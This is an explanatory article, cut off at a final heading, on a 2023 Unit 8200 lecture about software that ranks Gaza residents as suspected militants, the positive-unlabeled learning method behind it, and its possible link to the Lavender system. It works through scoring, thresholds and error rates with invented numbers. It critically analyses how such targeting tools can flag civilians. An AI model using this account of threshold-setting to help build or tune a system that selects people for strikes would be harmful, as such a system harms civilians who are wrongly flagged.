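# The 2023 Unit 8200 lecture on using machine learning to identify militants

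## What did the colonel say at Tel Aviv University in February 2023?

On 13 February 2023, an Israeli intelligence officer known publicly only as Colonel Yoav spoke for about ten minutes at a conference on artificial intelligence at Tel Aviv University. He described software that takes a list of known members of an armed group and looks for other people who resemble them, and said his unit had used it in Gaza in May 2021. The Israeli press covered the lecture at the time. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Guardian cited it as evidence about Lavender, a system that, according to intelligence officers, scored Gaza residents as suspected militants.

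### The unit, the operation and the conference

Colonel Yoav commanded the Data Science and AI center of Unit 8200, part of the Intelligence Directorate of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), Israel's military. The unit works in signals intelligence, which covers phone calls, messages and other electronic traffic. Its use of machine learning was not itself secret. *From Traffic Analysis to Artificial Intelligence*, a paper on the IDF's website by three of the unit's officers, G., G. and L., describes it at length. They served in a different part of the unit, the Data Analytics Center, whose linguists and analysts handle the raw material first, but their account is a good guide to what the unit wanted from the technology.

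Under the old method, an analyst wrote explicit rules for retrieving, for example, everything connected with a militant cell, and had to maintain those rules by hand. In the new method, as G. and colleagues describe it, the analyst enters samples of "known objects belonging to terrorist cells" and the software returns other objects that behaved similarly. The analyst then marks the suggestions as good or bad, which improves the next round. Separate technology centres inside Unit 8200 build this software with the analysts, and Colonel Yoav's centre was probably one of them. The NZ Herald dates an intensified overhaul of the whole unit to 2020, under its commander at the time, Yossi Sariel.

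The May 2021 operation, which the IDF called Guardian of the Walls, was a campaign against Hamas and other armed groups in Gaza that lasted from 10 to 21 May. Israel advertised its use of AI in that fighting almost at once. *Israel's Targeting AI*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites the headlines about a first "AI War" that followed. Nearly two years later, in February 2023, the colonel added an example to this general claim and explained it step by step.

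The colonel spoke on the first day of Tel Aviv University's AI Week. The 2023 conference ran in person from 13 to 15 February, according to the university's *AI WEEK 2023* page. AI Week has taken place every year since 2019, and the university's *AI Week* page lists the military among its participants, alongside industry, academics, government and entrepreneurs.

### The talk, step by step

The lecture is described in news reports from February 2023 and in 2024 articles by journalists who had the recording. According to the Guardian, its title referred to digital data and artificial intelligence in intelligence work. Davies and McKernan (2024), in *Intelligence Video raises doubt over IDF denial it finds targets using AI*, quote the colonel offering an "example of one of the tools we use". He described a group of militants, only some of whom the unit knows. With its "data science magic powder",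 he said, the unit could "find the rest of them". He also described the purpose more bluntly as "finding new terrorists".

The colonel's example, from the May 2021 operation, concerned Hamas missile squad commanders and anti-tank missile operatives. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by Yuval Abraham, quotes him as saying, "Using the system, we managed to identify Hamas missile squad commanders." Abraham's reporting team had obtained the slides and the footage. By that account, the unit first used the tool in that operation.

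Then he explained how it works. The Jerusalem Post printed the steps in 2023, in this order:

1. Take the original subgroup, meaning the members the unit already knows.
2. Calculate their "close circle", which the newspaper glosses as their personal connections.
3. Calculate the "relevant features". A feature is a measured attribute of a person that the model uses to compute a score.
4. Rank the results and determine the threshold, the score above which the system flags a person.
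5. Use intelligence officers' feedback to improve the algorithm.

The newspaper adds in its own words that, as a last stage, the unit uses classified digital platforms to locate the targets. According to +972 Magazine, the slides illustrate the same sequence, in which the machine receives data about existing Hamas operatives, learns their features, and rates other Palestinians by their similarity to the operatives. Human Rights Watch (2024), in a review of the IDF's digital tools in Gaza, identifies the technique in the presentation as positive-unlabeled learning, which trains a model on known members of a class and a mixed pool of people whose status is unconfirmed.

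The fourth step matters most, and its wording varies in print. +972 Magazine gives it as "determine the threshold [at which to attack a target]", but the magazine added the words in brackets. Without them, it is unclear what happens to a person above the threshold, who might be referred to an officer for study or put on a list for a strike. The second step, calculating the "close circle", is also vague. It could mean that the software searches only among the associates of known militants, or that it searches the whole population and treats closeness to a militant as one attribute among many. The second kind of search would cover far more people.

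The Jerusalem Post quotes the colonel as saying that new digital methods "helped produce 200 new target assets" during the operation, whereas in the past "there were times when this took us almost a year". He called this speedup breaking the human barrier. He also assured the audience that people, not the software, make the decisions.

The colonel also described difficulty keeping the unit's systems running. The Jerusalem Post quotes him as saying that the platforms "go crazy with a lot of edge cases during wartime". Edge cases are rare situations that a program's designers did not plan for. The unit updated the systems 150 times in ten days. An update could be anything from a repaired display to a retrained model, so the number is weak evidence about how the scoring changed. It does suggest that the software was unfinished when the war began, or at least that the war kept breaking it.

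### Where the press reports differ

Ynetnews, the English site of a large Israeli daily, also covered the lecture in February 2023 or soon after, as did the trade magazine Israel Defense in *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*. Both agree with The Jerusalem Post on the operation, the unit and the figure of 200, but the reports differ on several other points.

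| Report | Whom the tool found | What followed | The work it replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Jerusalem Post | At least one missile squad commander and one anti-tank missile unit | The IDF was able to "target" them | "Almost a year", for the 200 targets |
| Ynetnews | Leaders of rocket units | "Eliminate them" | "Hundreds of hours", now seconds |
| Israel Defense | Commanders of missile units, and other militants | Identification only | Weeks, with hundreds of investigators, now seconds |

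The count of two commanders is the easiest claim to set aside. The Jerusalem Post opens with "at least two Hamas commanders", but its supporting sentence mentions one commander and one anti-tank unit. The passages that journalists have quoted from the recording give no count. In them, the colonel speaks of missile squad commanders in the plural, as a class of people the system could find, and Israel Defense understood him the same way. The reporter seems to have derived "at least two" from this general statement.

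It is harder to establish whether the IDF killed these men. Ynetnews reports the colonel as saying that the system managed to identify the leaders "and eliminate them", but software that ranks people cannot literally do the second. +972 Magazine's quotation from the footage uses "identify", while The Jerusalem Post uses "target", which can mean either marking someone or striking him. The IDF may well have killed some of them, since it was looking for them because it was at war with them. But the quotations from the recording support only the claim that the system identified them, and nobody has published a name, a date or a strike that would link an identification to a killing.

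Ynetnews and Israel Defense also differ on the tool's purpose. Ynetnews reported that the system picked out rocket unit leaders "from a large pool of known militants", which would mean it sorted people already identified to find those in charge. Israel Defense reported that it started with "a list of previously incriminated people" and found other people who were dangerous. The recording confirms the Israel Defense version, because a tool that finds "the rest" of a partly known group has to look outside the list. This difference is serious for people in Gaza who were on no list, because such a tool could flag them.

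The two figures for the labour saved differ by at least a factor of ten. One analyst works "hundreds of hours" in a couple of months, while hundreds of investigators working for weeks would spend many thousands of hours. Yet the sentences around the figures are so similar (one of the most substantial, or most significant, tools we have built; dangerous individuals, or dangerous people) that they read like two translations of a single Hebrew text, perhaps a press handout. If so, one translator may have turned hundreds of hours of investigators' work into hundreds of investigators, or the other may have left out the investigators. Both figures are consistent with "almost a year", because the year refers to a whole bank of targets and the hours to a single search. "Seconds" can only be the time the computer needs to produce a ranking, not including any checking by an officer.

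The reports also differ on what the unit updated. The Jerusalem Post quotes the colonel as saying "our systems", while Israel Defense writes that the unit upgraded "the system" about 150 times, which suggests that all the updates were to the one tool he had just described. The Jerusalem Post's version is better evidence because it quotes him directly.

### Did the 200 targets come from this tool?

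The lecture's only hard number about output is 200 targets, and the reports do not quite support reading this as 200 people whom the software picked out. The Jerusalem Post credits "new digital methods" that "helped produce" the targets. Israel Defense credits "the AI tools built in Unit 8200", also in the plural. Ynetnews comes closest to that reading with 200 targets "for elimination", which sounds like people, but it too credits "the technology built by Unit 8200" in general.

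Others have told the same story about the IDF as a whole. Calcalist's *The IDF was among the first militaries in the world* reports a conference talk by Liran Antebi, a researcher at Tel Aviv University, who said that the IDF generated 200 quality targets in 12 days during the May 2021 operation, a process that had once taken a year. The number and the comparison match the colonel's almost word for word, but the account doesn't mention his tool. Antebi may have been repeating his figure loosely, or the colonel may have been quoting an institutional figure to which his center had contributed. The IDF had other systems that could have contributed to such a total. Israel Defense lists the colonel's tool beside two earlier ones, the Alchemist and the Gospel. The Gospel suggests buildings and other physical objects rather than people, and the term "target asset" could cover either.

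The comparison with the past has some independent support. 寺内 (2026), in *ガザ攻撃における AI 意思決定支援システムの運用とその様相*, a commentary from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, cites a Time magazine interview with Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF. Mimran said that when he served, between 2010 and 2015, a team of about 20 intelligence officers needed about 250 days to assemble 200 to 250 targets. That is "almost a year" if one counts working days. The work comes to 20 to 25 officer-days per target, or 160 to 200 hours on an eight-hour day, which is close to the "hundreds of hours" in Ynetnews.

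The older pace was probably less than one new target a day, compared with about 20 a day in May 2021. Mimran also attributes the change to AI in general. The safest reading is that a set of tools, including the colonel's, contributed to about 200 new targets, and that his tool's share is unknown. The published accounts also omit how many of the 200 were people, and how many of those people were in fact militants. Without that last number, readers can judge the speed of the process from the 200 targets but not its accuracy.

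### How public was it?

+972 Magazine calls the event a "private lecture" but notes that the Israeli media reported on it at the time. According to the Guardian's online edition, the organisers told the audience not to record the colonel. Yet the university hosted the video of the talk, and the IDF told the newspaper that it had approved his participation. The video had fewer than 100 views until shortly before the Guardian wrote about it in April 2024.

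The content of the lecture was therefore not private. The restriction is consistent with an effort to protect the colonel, whose surname remains unpublished, although Israel Defense ran a credited photograph of him at the conference with its report. The Japanese commentary cites an interview with a Unit 8200 colonel about military AI, which the Israeli news site Walla published five days after the lecture. It is unclear whether this was the same officer, but the unit was plainly willing to talk about military AI that week.

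The colonel had permission to speak and was presenting his center's work to researchers and companies, so he had every reason to make the tool sound fast and successful. His claims about its performance deserve the skepticism one would give any such presentation, but his description of the method deserves less, because he gave it freely, more than a year before anyone had asked the IDF about Lavender.

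## How does positive-unlabeled learning find unknown members of a group?

An intelligence unit looking for unknown militants has a list of people it believes are militants, and records on a great many other people. It rarely has a list of people confirmed not to be militants, because nobody spends the weeks needed to confirm that. A classifier (a program that sorts cases into two classes) normally learns from examples of both classes. Positive-unlabeled learning, the technique that Human Rights Watch recognised in the colonel's lecture, trains a classifier without the list of confirmed non-militants.

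Most uses of positive-unlabeled learning have nothing to do with intelligence work. The survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, which list the diseases a doctor has diagnosed but usually not the ones a patient doesn't have. Someone without a diabetes diagnosis may not have diabetes, or may have it but never have seen a doctor about it.

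In positive-unlabeled learning, known members of the group are labeled, and everyone else belongs to an unlabeled pool of hidden members and non-members. The class prior is the true share of members in the whole population, and the label frequency, written c, is the share of members who are already labeled. Human Rights Watch glosses unlabeled data as "negative", which is inexact because the unlabeled pool includes the hidden members the method is meant to find.

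### From a list to a probability

The simplest version of the method trains an ordinary classifier to tell labeled people from unlabeled ones, deliberately treating all the unlabeled people as non-members even though some may be members. For a person with features x, the classifier estimates P(labeled | x), the chance that someone with those features is already on the list. The unit wants to know the chance that he is a member. Elkan and Noto (2008) proved in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* that, under one assumption, a single division converts the first probability into the second.

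The assumption is that the known members are a random sample of all members, so that every member has the same chance c of being on the list, whatever his features. Only members can be on the list, so:

P(labeled | x) = P(member | x) × P(labeled | member, x)

By the assumption, the last term equals c for everyone. Dividing both sides by c gives the result:

P(member | x) = P(labeled | x) / c

In an invented example, a territory has 1,000,000 people, of whom 30,000 belong to an armed group, and the unit knows 5,000 of those members. The class prior is 3% and c is 1/6. If the classifier gives a man an output of 0.1, people with his features have a 0.1 ÷ (1/6) = 60% chance of membership. The chance is slightly lower for someone who isn't already a known member. Of 100 people with those features, 60 are members and 10 of those are known, which leaves 50 unknown members among 90 people, or 56%.

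In this territory, a raw output of 0.1 means a person is about 60% likely to be a militant, not 10%, because the output must be divided by c. No output should exceed c, so a score of 0.167 means certainty. Dividing every score by the same constant doesn't change their order, so a unit can rank people without knowing how many militants there are. It needs c only to convert a score into a probability.

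Elkan and Noto estimate c by setting some known members aside and averaging the classifier's output for them. On artificial data, this gave 0.1928, when the true value was 0.2. But Bekker and Davis point out that the estimate depends on members and non-members being separable. If many non-members share the members' features, the average falls below c and every estimated probability is too high. Suppose the known militants in the invented territory have features that, on average, indicate only a 60% chance of membership. Their average output would be 0.1, so the unit would take c to be 1/10 and conclude from the man's score of 0.1 that he was certain to be a militant.

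Other methods build the correction into the training itself. A classifier learns by minimising its risk, meaning its average penalty for errors, and without confirmed non-members nobody can calculate the penalty on non-members directly. But one can calculate the penalty as if everyone were a non-member and subtract the part that comes from members. With π for the class prior, this unbiased estimate of the risk is:

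R = π × E₊[ℓ(+) − ℓ(−)] + E[ℓ(−)]

Here ℓ(+) is the penalty when the right answer is "member", and ℓ(−) is the penalty when it is "non-member". E₊ is the average over known members, and E is the average over the whole population. When a flexible model, such as a large neural network, is trained this way, the subtraction can push the estimated penalty on non-members below zero, even though a real penalty is never negative. Non-negative risk estimation keeps the estimate from falling below zero.

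Which variant of positive-unlabeled learning Unit 8200 chose probably matters little. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared the main families of methods in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* and found that none performed best across all datasets and measures. Some of the early, simple methods did well.

### How the colonel's steps fit

The steps that The Jerusalem Post printed map onto the method fairly closely.

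| Step in the lecture | Counterpart in the method | What the press accounts leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Known subgroup | The labeled members | How many there were, and how sure the unit was of each |
| Close circle | A limit on the unlabeled pool, or one more feature | Which of the two, and how close counts as close |
| Relevant features | The measurements x | Which ones, and whether officers or software chose them |
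| Ranking and threshold | Sorted scores and a cut-off | Where the cut-off lay, and what chance of membership it stood for |

The list, the features and the ranking are standard, but the close circle is unusual. The method doesn't set a threshold, so someone has to choose one.

The features are probably indirect clues. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025), an article on the laws of war, calls them proxy features and compares them to a uniform. A soldier is a lawful target because he belongs to the enemy's forces, and his uniform is good evidence that he does. Militants in Gaza don't wear uniforms, but several weak clues together can be strong evidence. Human Rights Watch cites examples from a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the unit's former commander, such as being in a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones.

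### Where to draw the line

In the invented territory, 25,000 hidden members live among 970,000 non-members, so misclassifying even a small share of the non-members affects a lot of people.

| Threshold | Hidden members flagged | Non-members wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40% (10,000) | 0.1% (970) | 91% |
| Middle | 80% (20,000) | 1% (9,700) | 67% |
| Loose | 95% (23,750) | 3% (29,100) | 45% |

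Precision is the share of flagged people who are members. Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one adds 3,750 members and 19,400 non-members, so only about one in six of the additional people is a member. Wolf describes the same dilemma in legal terms, writing that a higher standard protects civilians but misses more fighters, and that a commander has to quantify both effects before deciding.

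The table also shows why "accuracy" can be misleading. A system that flagged nobody would classify 97% of this population correctly. The 90% accuracy that Fortune (2024) reports for Lavender is hard to interpret without knowing what the officers counted.

Searching only the close circles of known militants seems to improve precision, because members are more common there. Suppose these circles contain 100,000 people who are not on the list, and 15,000 of them are hidden members. The share of members in the pool would rise from 2.5% to 15%. With the middle threshold's error rates, the system would flag 12,000 members and 850 non-members, for a precision of 93%.

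But the error rate would not stay at 1%. The non-members in these circles are the relatives and colleagues of militants, who call the same numbers and visit the same houses. Contact with a militant may be the most useful feature for searching the whole population, but it does little to separate members from non-members in a pool where everybody has it. If the system wrongly flagged 10% of these non-members, or 8,500 people, precision would drop to 59%, below the 67% for a search of the whole territory. The narrower search becomes less precise than the wider one once its error rate exceeds about 7%. It would also miss all 10,000 hidden members outside the circles, who may be the ones the unit most needs help finding.

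### Known militants are not a random sample

Elkan and Noto's division requires the listed members to be a random sample of the group, but an intelligence unit's list of militants is not random. A militant presumably gets on it because the unit intercepted his calls, an informer knew him, or he was senior enough to attract attention.

Bekker and Davis describe a common bias in which members who resemble non-members are less likely to be labeled, just as doctors more often miss a disease with few symptoms. They prove in their survey that if the chance of a label rises steadily with how clearly someone looks like a member, the ranking keeps its order, although the probabilities are still wrong.

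The estimates are worse when the list of known members depends on the unit's own coverage. Suppose half of the 30,000 members communicate by phone and half by courier, and the unit knows 4,000 of the phone users and 1,000 of the courier users. If one phone user and one courier user each have a 60% chance of being a member, the classifier will score them 0.16 and 0.04. Dividing both scores by 1/6, the share of all members the unit knows, gives 96% and 24%. The tool would steer officers toward the type of people the unit already knew how to find, whether or not they were members, and away from the rest.

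The list of known members also goes out of date. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, write that the assumption of representative examples "rarely holds in practice", which they attribute to change over time, differences between settings and deliberate manipulation. All of these seem likely in Gaza. Militants who learn that their phone use identifies them will change it, and in wartime displaced families change address as often as fugitives do.

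Teisseyre, Martens and colleagues (2025) write in *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* that existing corrections for biased labeling either estimate each member's chance of having a label or make overly restrictive assumptions about how the labels arose. Their method rests on a more general assumption and predicted better in their experiments. But *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) still describes random labeling as a standard assumption in the field. Any correction needs some knowledge or assumption about how the list became biased, and for a unit hunting militants that means knowing something about the ones it has missed.

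The method also assumes that everyone labeled as a member really is one. Human Rights Watch describes the people on the military's list as suspects. If some of them are civilians, the software also learns to identify people like those civilians.

### Checking the answers

If the list were random, the unit could measure how many members its tool catches by holding back some known militants and counting how many the tool recovers. But Bekker and Davis show that one cannot estimate the tool's precision from labeled and unlabeled data alone, because a short list may mean that the group is small or that the unit has missed most of it.

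Suppose the tool recovers 80% of the militants held back and flags 29,700 people who are not on the list. If there are 25,000 hidden members, 20,000 of the flagged people are members and precision is 67%. If there are only 10,000 hidden members, 8,000 of the flagged people are members and precision is 27%. The unit's data could look identical in both cases. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* shows that such measurements can be corrected if the class prior, here the share of members among people not on the list, is known, but a clandestine group keeps its size secret.

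The remaining option is to check cases independently. Elkan and Noto could test their method on a protein database because the 348 positives hidden among its 4,906 unlabeled records had already been identified by hand. Wang and colleagues found that many published algorithms are tuned with confirmed negative examples, which a real user would not have. Thoroughly investigating 300 randomly chosen people flagged by the colonel's tool would estimate its precision to within about five percentage points. None of the press accounts of the lecture mentions such a check.

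They do mention feedback from officers, which could help a great deal. Each person an officer correctly clears is a confirmed non-member, which the method otherwise lacks, and Wang and colleagues note that even some negative data can greatly improve a classifier. The feedback helps if the officer uses information the software didn't have. An officer who judges whether the score seems plausible from the same phone records will mostly agree with it.

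Suppose officers reviewing the middle threshold's list confirm all 20,000 members but clear only half of the 9,700 non-members. If the unit adds everyone they confirmed to the list of known militants, that list will have 29,850 names, of which 4,850, or 16%, are civilians. The next version of the model will learn from them. Officers never review members below the threshold, so this feedback can't reveal them.

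Outcome data for systems like this are rare. Ramati's doctoral thesis, *Do Algorithms Dream Up Electric Terrorists?* (2025), reports some for a tool that the Israeli Security Agency, the domestic intelligence service, began using in the West Bank in January 2016. The tool scored Palestinians on how likely they were to carry out an attack alone, and agents fed their decisions back into it. A retired agent told Ramati that the alerts became more relevant over time, but that the tool kept producing about twenty names whether the period was tense or calm.

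Ramati identified 104 people whom the tool flagged, the agency arrested and prosecutors then indicted. None of their files recorded a weapon, a letter of intent or a witness to a planned attack. Attacks had begun to fall before the tool was in use, and the difference between the periods before and after was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). Ramati, who had worked as a defence lawyer in the military courts that heard such cases, concludes that the tool was not much better than choosing at random from young men who fitted the initial profile.

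That goes further than the evidence, since there was no control group and an arrest makes it impossible to see whether the man would have carried out the attack he may have been planning. Predicting an attack is also a different and probably harder task than recognising membership. The thesis is more useful as evidence of how an agency judges its own tool. The agency's head credited the tool with helping to stop 1,100 attacks, and Ramati found no sign that anyone had tested that figure against a comparison group.

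### Is the method fit for identifying targets?

Human Rights Watch argues that positive-unlabeled learning is "not an adequate tool" for informing decisions about who is a lawful target, mainly because the criteria come from an algorithm and from data that are probably biased and incomplete, rather than from the laws of war. Those laws presume that a person is a civilian, but legal behaviour can raise a person's suspicion score. The organisation adds that the process relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork" because so many people in the data have no confirmed status.

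"Guesswork" is too strong a word for the method, because Elkan and Noto proved that one can draw sound inferences from people of unknown status when its assumptions hold. Calling it "unsubstantiated" is fair if nobody has checked the results. Wolf is more open to such tools and sees no inherent reason for them to produce more false positives than people do. But Wolf's first precaution is to establish the false positive rate, because without it a commander cannot judge whether the method separates fighters from civilians well enough to be lawful.

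The usual reply is that a ranking only helps analysts decide where to look. In a statement on its data tools that names Lavender and the Gospel, the IDF (2024) says they are meant to focus the analyst on relevant information and cannot be the sole basis for identifying a target. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) cites the Israeli academics Tal Mimran, the former legal adviser, and Gal Dahan, who call using such tools "a very preliminary" part of the process.

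If a unit works that way, the method can be very useful. In the invented territory, only one in 40 unlisted people is a hidden member, compared with two in three of those flagged at the middle threshold, and the 9,700 mistakes waste analysts' time rather than kill civilians. Elliott accepts that the tools can be useful in this role but sees a danger in letting their initial results replace the analysis that should follow.

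Whether that happens depends partly on staffing. A hundred officers would need about 37 eight-hour days to spend one hour on each of the 29,700 flagged people. With the loose threshold, they would need 66 days. If a unit lowers the threshold without adding officers or time, each person gets less scrutiny, and more of the people on the list are civilians.

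## How did reporters connect the lecture to Lavender, and how strong is the link?

Israeli intelligence officers say that something like this happened in Gaza in late 2023. On 3 April 2024, +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call published Yuval Abraham's interviews with six of them. All six had served in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and had first-hand experience of using AI to choose people to kill. They described Lavender, a system that nobody had named in public before. Fortune notes that +972 shared the accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's coverage of them is not an independent source.

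Outsiders can't question the six anonymous officers, but Abraham supported their accounts with two pieces of evidence from named or traceable people: the colonel's lecture and a book by the colonel's commander. The lecture is useful because it came almost eight months before the war.

### From "like Lavender" to Lavender

Abraham wrote in +972 Magazine that the colonel had "hinted at the existence of human target machines like Lavender" in the lecture, but he did not say that the colonel was describing Lavender itself. The article then quotes the colonel's assurance that people make the decisions, and contrasts it with what officers who used Lavender say happened "in practice". Their accounts rebut his assurance only if the system he described is Lavender or closely related to it.

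The Guardian then reported on the video, in print on 12 April. Davies and McKernan contrasted the talk with the IDF's denial that it uses AI to identify militants. That contrast doesn't depend on the tool being Lavender, because any tool that finds unknown militants would raise the same question about the denial.

In September 2024, Human Rights Watch went further and said it believed the tool was "either Lavender or another tool that relies on the same underlying technology". It also acknowledged that it had no access to Lavender.

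By 2026 some experts had dropped the qualification. Taylor Kate Woodcock, a researcher in international law, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, published a paper on Lavender that June. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Rehak states as fact that Lavender uses positive-unlabeled learning. He may be right, but the officers who described Lavender's training didn't name the technique, and Human Rights Watch identified it from the colonel's presentation. Attributing the technique to Lavender because of the lecture assumes that the lecture describes Lavender, so the technique can't prove that it does.

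### What the officers described

According to the officers, Lavender drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and scored almost every one of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Like the colonel's tool, it learned from known militants, in this case members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.

The army needed Lavender because of a change in policy. In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and intelligence staff could build a case against each of a few dozen men. After 7 October the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, regardless of rank. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that Israel hadn't routinely tracked junior members and didn't know who they were.

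Four of the six officers said that Lavender marked about 37,000 people, most of them junior. That is 1.6% of Gaza's population. B. described that figure as a peak rather than a fixed total, since the number "depends on where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is".

The officers also listed typical mistakes. Lavender flagged police and civil defense workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. B. thought that phones passed to a son, a brother or a stranger caused most of the errors.

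Another officer, who had worked with the data science team that trained the system, said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defense workers and other employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry in the training data. He objected that this would lead the software to pick out more people whose communications looked like those of civilians. Only one officer makes this claim, but he was close to the work, and his account would help explain why B. saw civil defense workers among the targets.

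### What the 90% figure can show

According to the officers, Lavender was at first only an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found it 90% accurate. The army then let officers act on Lavender's lists without examining the evidence behind each name.

The check was sensible because it sampled people the system had flagged, so it estimated precision, the share of flagged people who were correctly identified. That figure matters most to someone on the list. With 300 cases, the sampling error is about 3.4 percentage points either way, so the true precision would probably lie between 87% and 93%. For 37,000 flagged people, 90% precision means 3,700 mistakes, with a likely range of about 2,400 to 5,000.

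But the staff may have sampled a different list from the one used in that calculation. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Suppose the list held 20,000 names when the staff checked it, and a lower threshold later added 17,000 people, of whom 60% were militants. Precision over the whole list would fall to 76%, and 8,800 people would be wrongly marked.

B. said that the army at times defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the machine then listed civil defense personnel and police officers. Under the broader definition, listing a police officer counts as correct, so a new check could have found 90% accuracy again even though the list contained many more people who did no fighting.

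It isn't clear which definition the original check used. The article says in one place that the check measured "affiliation with Hamas", and in another that the remaining 10% did not belong to the military wing. Hamas also runs Gaza's civil government, so many people are affiliated with it without being militants. If the staff accepted any affiliation, the share of real militants was below 90% from the start.

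The check may also have missed the error that B. considered most common. A reviewer can correctly confirm that a man belongs to Hamas, but the army can still kill his brother if the brother now carries the man's phone.

### How far to trust the testimony

The officers disagree about when the army relied on Lavender. One of them, E., said the army bombed junior militants on a large scale for no more than the first two weeks, then stopped to save bombs. Others said the sweeping approval to use Lavender came after about two weeks. Another said that a few weeks later, when ground forces were entering Gaza, the army began tracking everyone Lavender had marked. Each may have seen only the part of the war that his own office handled. Their disagreement makes it hard to say how many people the army attacked because of a Lavender score, though it casts little doubt on Lavender's existence, which the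 IDF acknowledges while calling it a database.

Before the Lavender investigation, Noah Sylvia, an analyst at RUSI, argued in its commentary on the Gospel that software was more likely to be finding patterns for human analysts than creating targets itself. In July 2024, he wrote in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that the reporting on Lavender had challenged many assumptions. But he called the facts in +972's reporting "contentious" and said that nobody could fully judge them unless the IDF opened its systems to outsiders.

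Sylvia (2025) reports in *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza* that the IDF had not done so a year later, and concludes that nobody could say specifically how the systems worked. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) notes that information on Lavender comes mainly from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. The lecture, one of the few other sources, supports the officers' claim that Unit 8200 had software for ranking people as suspected militants. It can't confirm the 37,000 names, the 90% or anything else about the war, because it was given before the war began.

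### Is it the same tool?

| | The tool in the lecture | Lavender, by the officers' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from | Known Hamas operatives | Known Hamas and Islamic Jihad operatives and, by one account, civil defense workers |
| Produces | A ranking of other people by similarity | A score from 1 to 100 for almost everyone in Gaza |
| Cut-off | A threshold the unit sets | A threshold that officers lowered when targets ran short |
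| People found | Missile squad commanders, anti-tank operatives | Mostly junior members |
| Number | Some part of 200 new targets | Up to 37,000 people |
| Origin | First used in May 2021 | Developed for the war that began in October 2023 |

The similarities in the first three rows are weaker evidence of a link than they look, because nearly any program that learns from known members of a group will rank other people and need a cut-off. Human Rights Watch thinks the Gospel, which looks for buildings rather than people, probably uses positive-unlabeled learning too. The three Unit 8200 officers who wrote on the IDF's website about their work described much the same procedure as a general way of searching intelligence data. One would expect two tools built by the same organisation to share a method, whether or not they share any code.

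The shared purpose is better evidence. Both tools search the population of Gaza for unknown members of armed groups, and it would be odd for an intelligence service to build a second such system from scratch within three years of first using one. The same people may also have worked on both. Abraham's source on the training data worked with "the military data science team that trained Lavender", and the colonel ran Unit 8200's Data Science and AI center. The magazine doesn't name the team, but the colonel's center is the obvious candidate.

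Nobody has reported that the colonel used the name Lavender. It doesn't appear in his published remarks or in the 2023 coverage by Ynetnews, Israel Defense and the Jerusalem Post, although Israel Defense named two of the IDF's other systems. Its absence is only weak evidence against the link. If the name was secret until April 2024, an officer speaking at a public university would have left it out even if he was describing Lavender.

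The dates are harder to reconcile. +972 Magazine says that the army first used the system described in the lecture in May 2021, and also that Lavender "was developed to create human targets in the current war". Taken literally, these statements describe different systems. But if the unit had started Lavender after 7 October, it would have had about two weeks to build software that scored some two million people, train it and pass the accuracy check. It is much more plausible that the unit adapted an existing system. The colonel's claim of 150 updates in ten days suggests that the unit was used to changing its software during a war.

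The two tools also found different kinds of people. The colonel's examples were men with particular jobs, and a program trained to recognise missile squad commanders won't necessarily recognise an ordinary foot soldier. To find junior members, the unit would have needed to train the program on known ones, and B. says Israel hadn't been tracking them. Junior members are at the centre of the case against Lavender. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, calls the killing of suspected junior operatives together with their families the war's defining feature, and argues that only the massive use of AI made it possible. The lecture contains no known example of a junior member. The gap may be smaller than it sounds, though, since a squad is small and its commander is hardly senior.

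The best explanation is that Lavender was developed from the tool in the lecture, probably with some of the same software but with new training data, a much larger group to find and a new use for the scores. This is an inference, and no officer has described such a history in print. The published evidence supports little more than Human Rights Watch's wording, "either Lavender or another tool". If the inference is right, the lecture is a fair guide to Lavender's method but a poor guide to its accuracy, because a model trained on different people for a different task will make different mistakes.

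### The words in brackets

The lecture comes closest to the officers' account of killing by score when the colonel mentions a threshold. In quoting that remark, +972 Magazine added the bracketed words "[at which to attack a target]". The Guardian's quotation does not include them, and the Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 commander reveals cyber use to target Hamas commander* reports him saying only "rank results and determine thresholds".

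The published parts of the talk fit a threshold for review better than a threshold for attack. In the Jerusalem Post's version, the colonel goes straight from thresholds to intelligence officers' feedback, which suggests that officers looked at the people above the threshold. In +972's own version, he goes on to say that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions". Neither remark proves that officers studied each case carefully. Editors normally use square brackets to explain quotations, and Abraham had the footage and the slides, so he may have had a reason for reading it as a threshold for attack.

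According to the officers, Lavender's scores at first only assisted analysts. About two weeks into the war, the army stopped requiring anyone to examine the evidence and began treating the output as an order, and a high score became nearly enough for a strike. The bracketed words would place that change before February 2023. They make the lecture sound more damning, but they also obscure the change, which is the most important part of the officers' account.

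The colonel's published words don't amount to an admission that the unit killed people based on a score, but readers who see the quotation elsewhere, perhaps without its brackets, could easily mistake it for one.

### The commander's book

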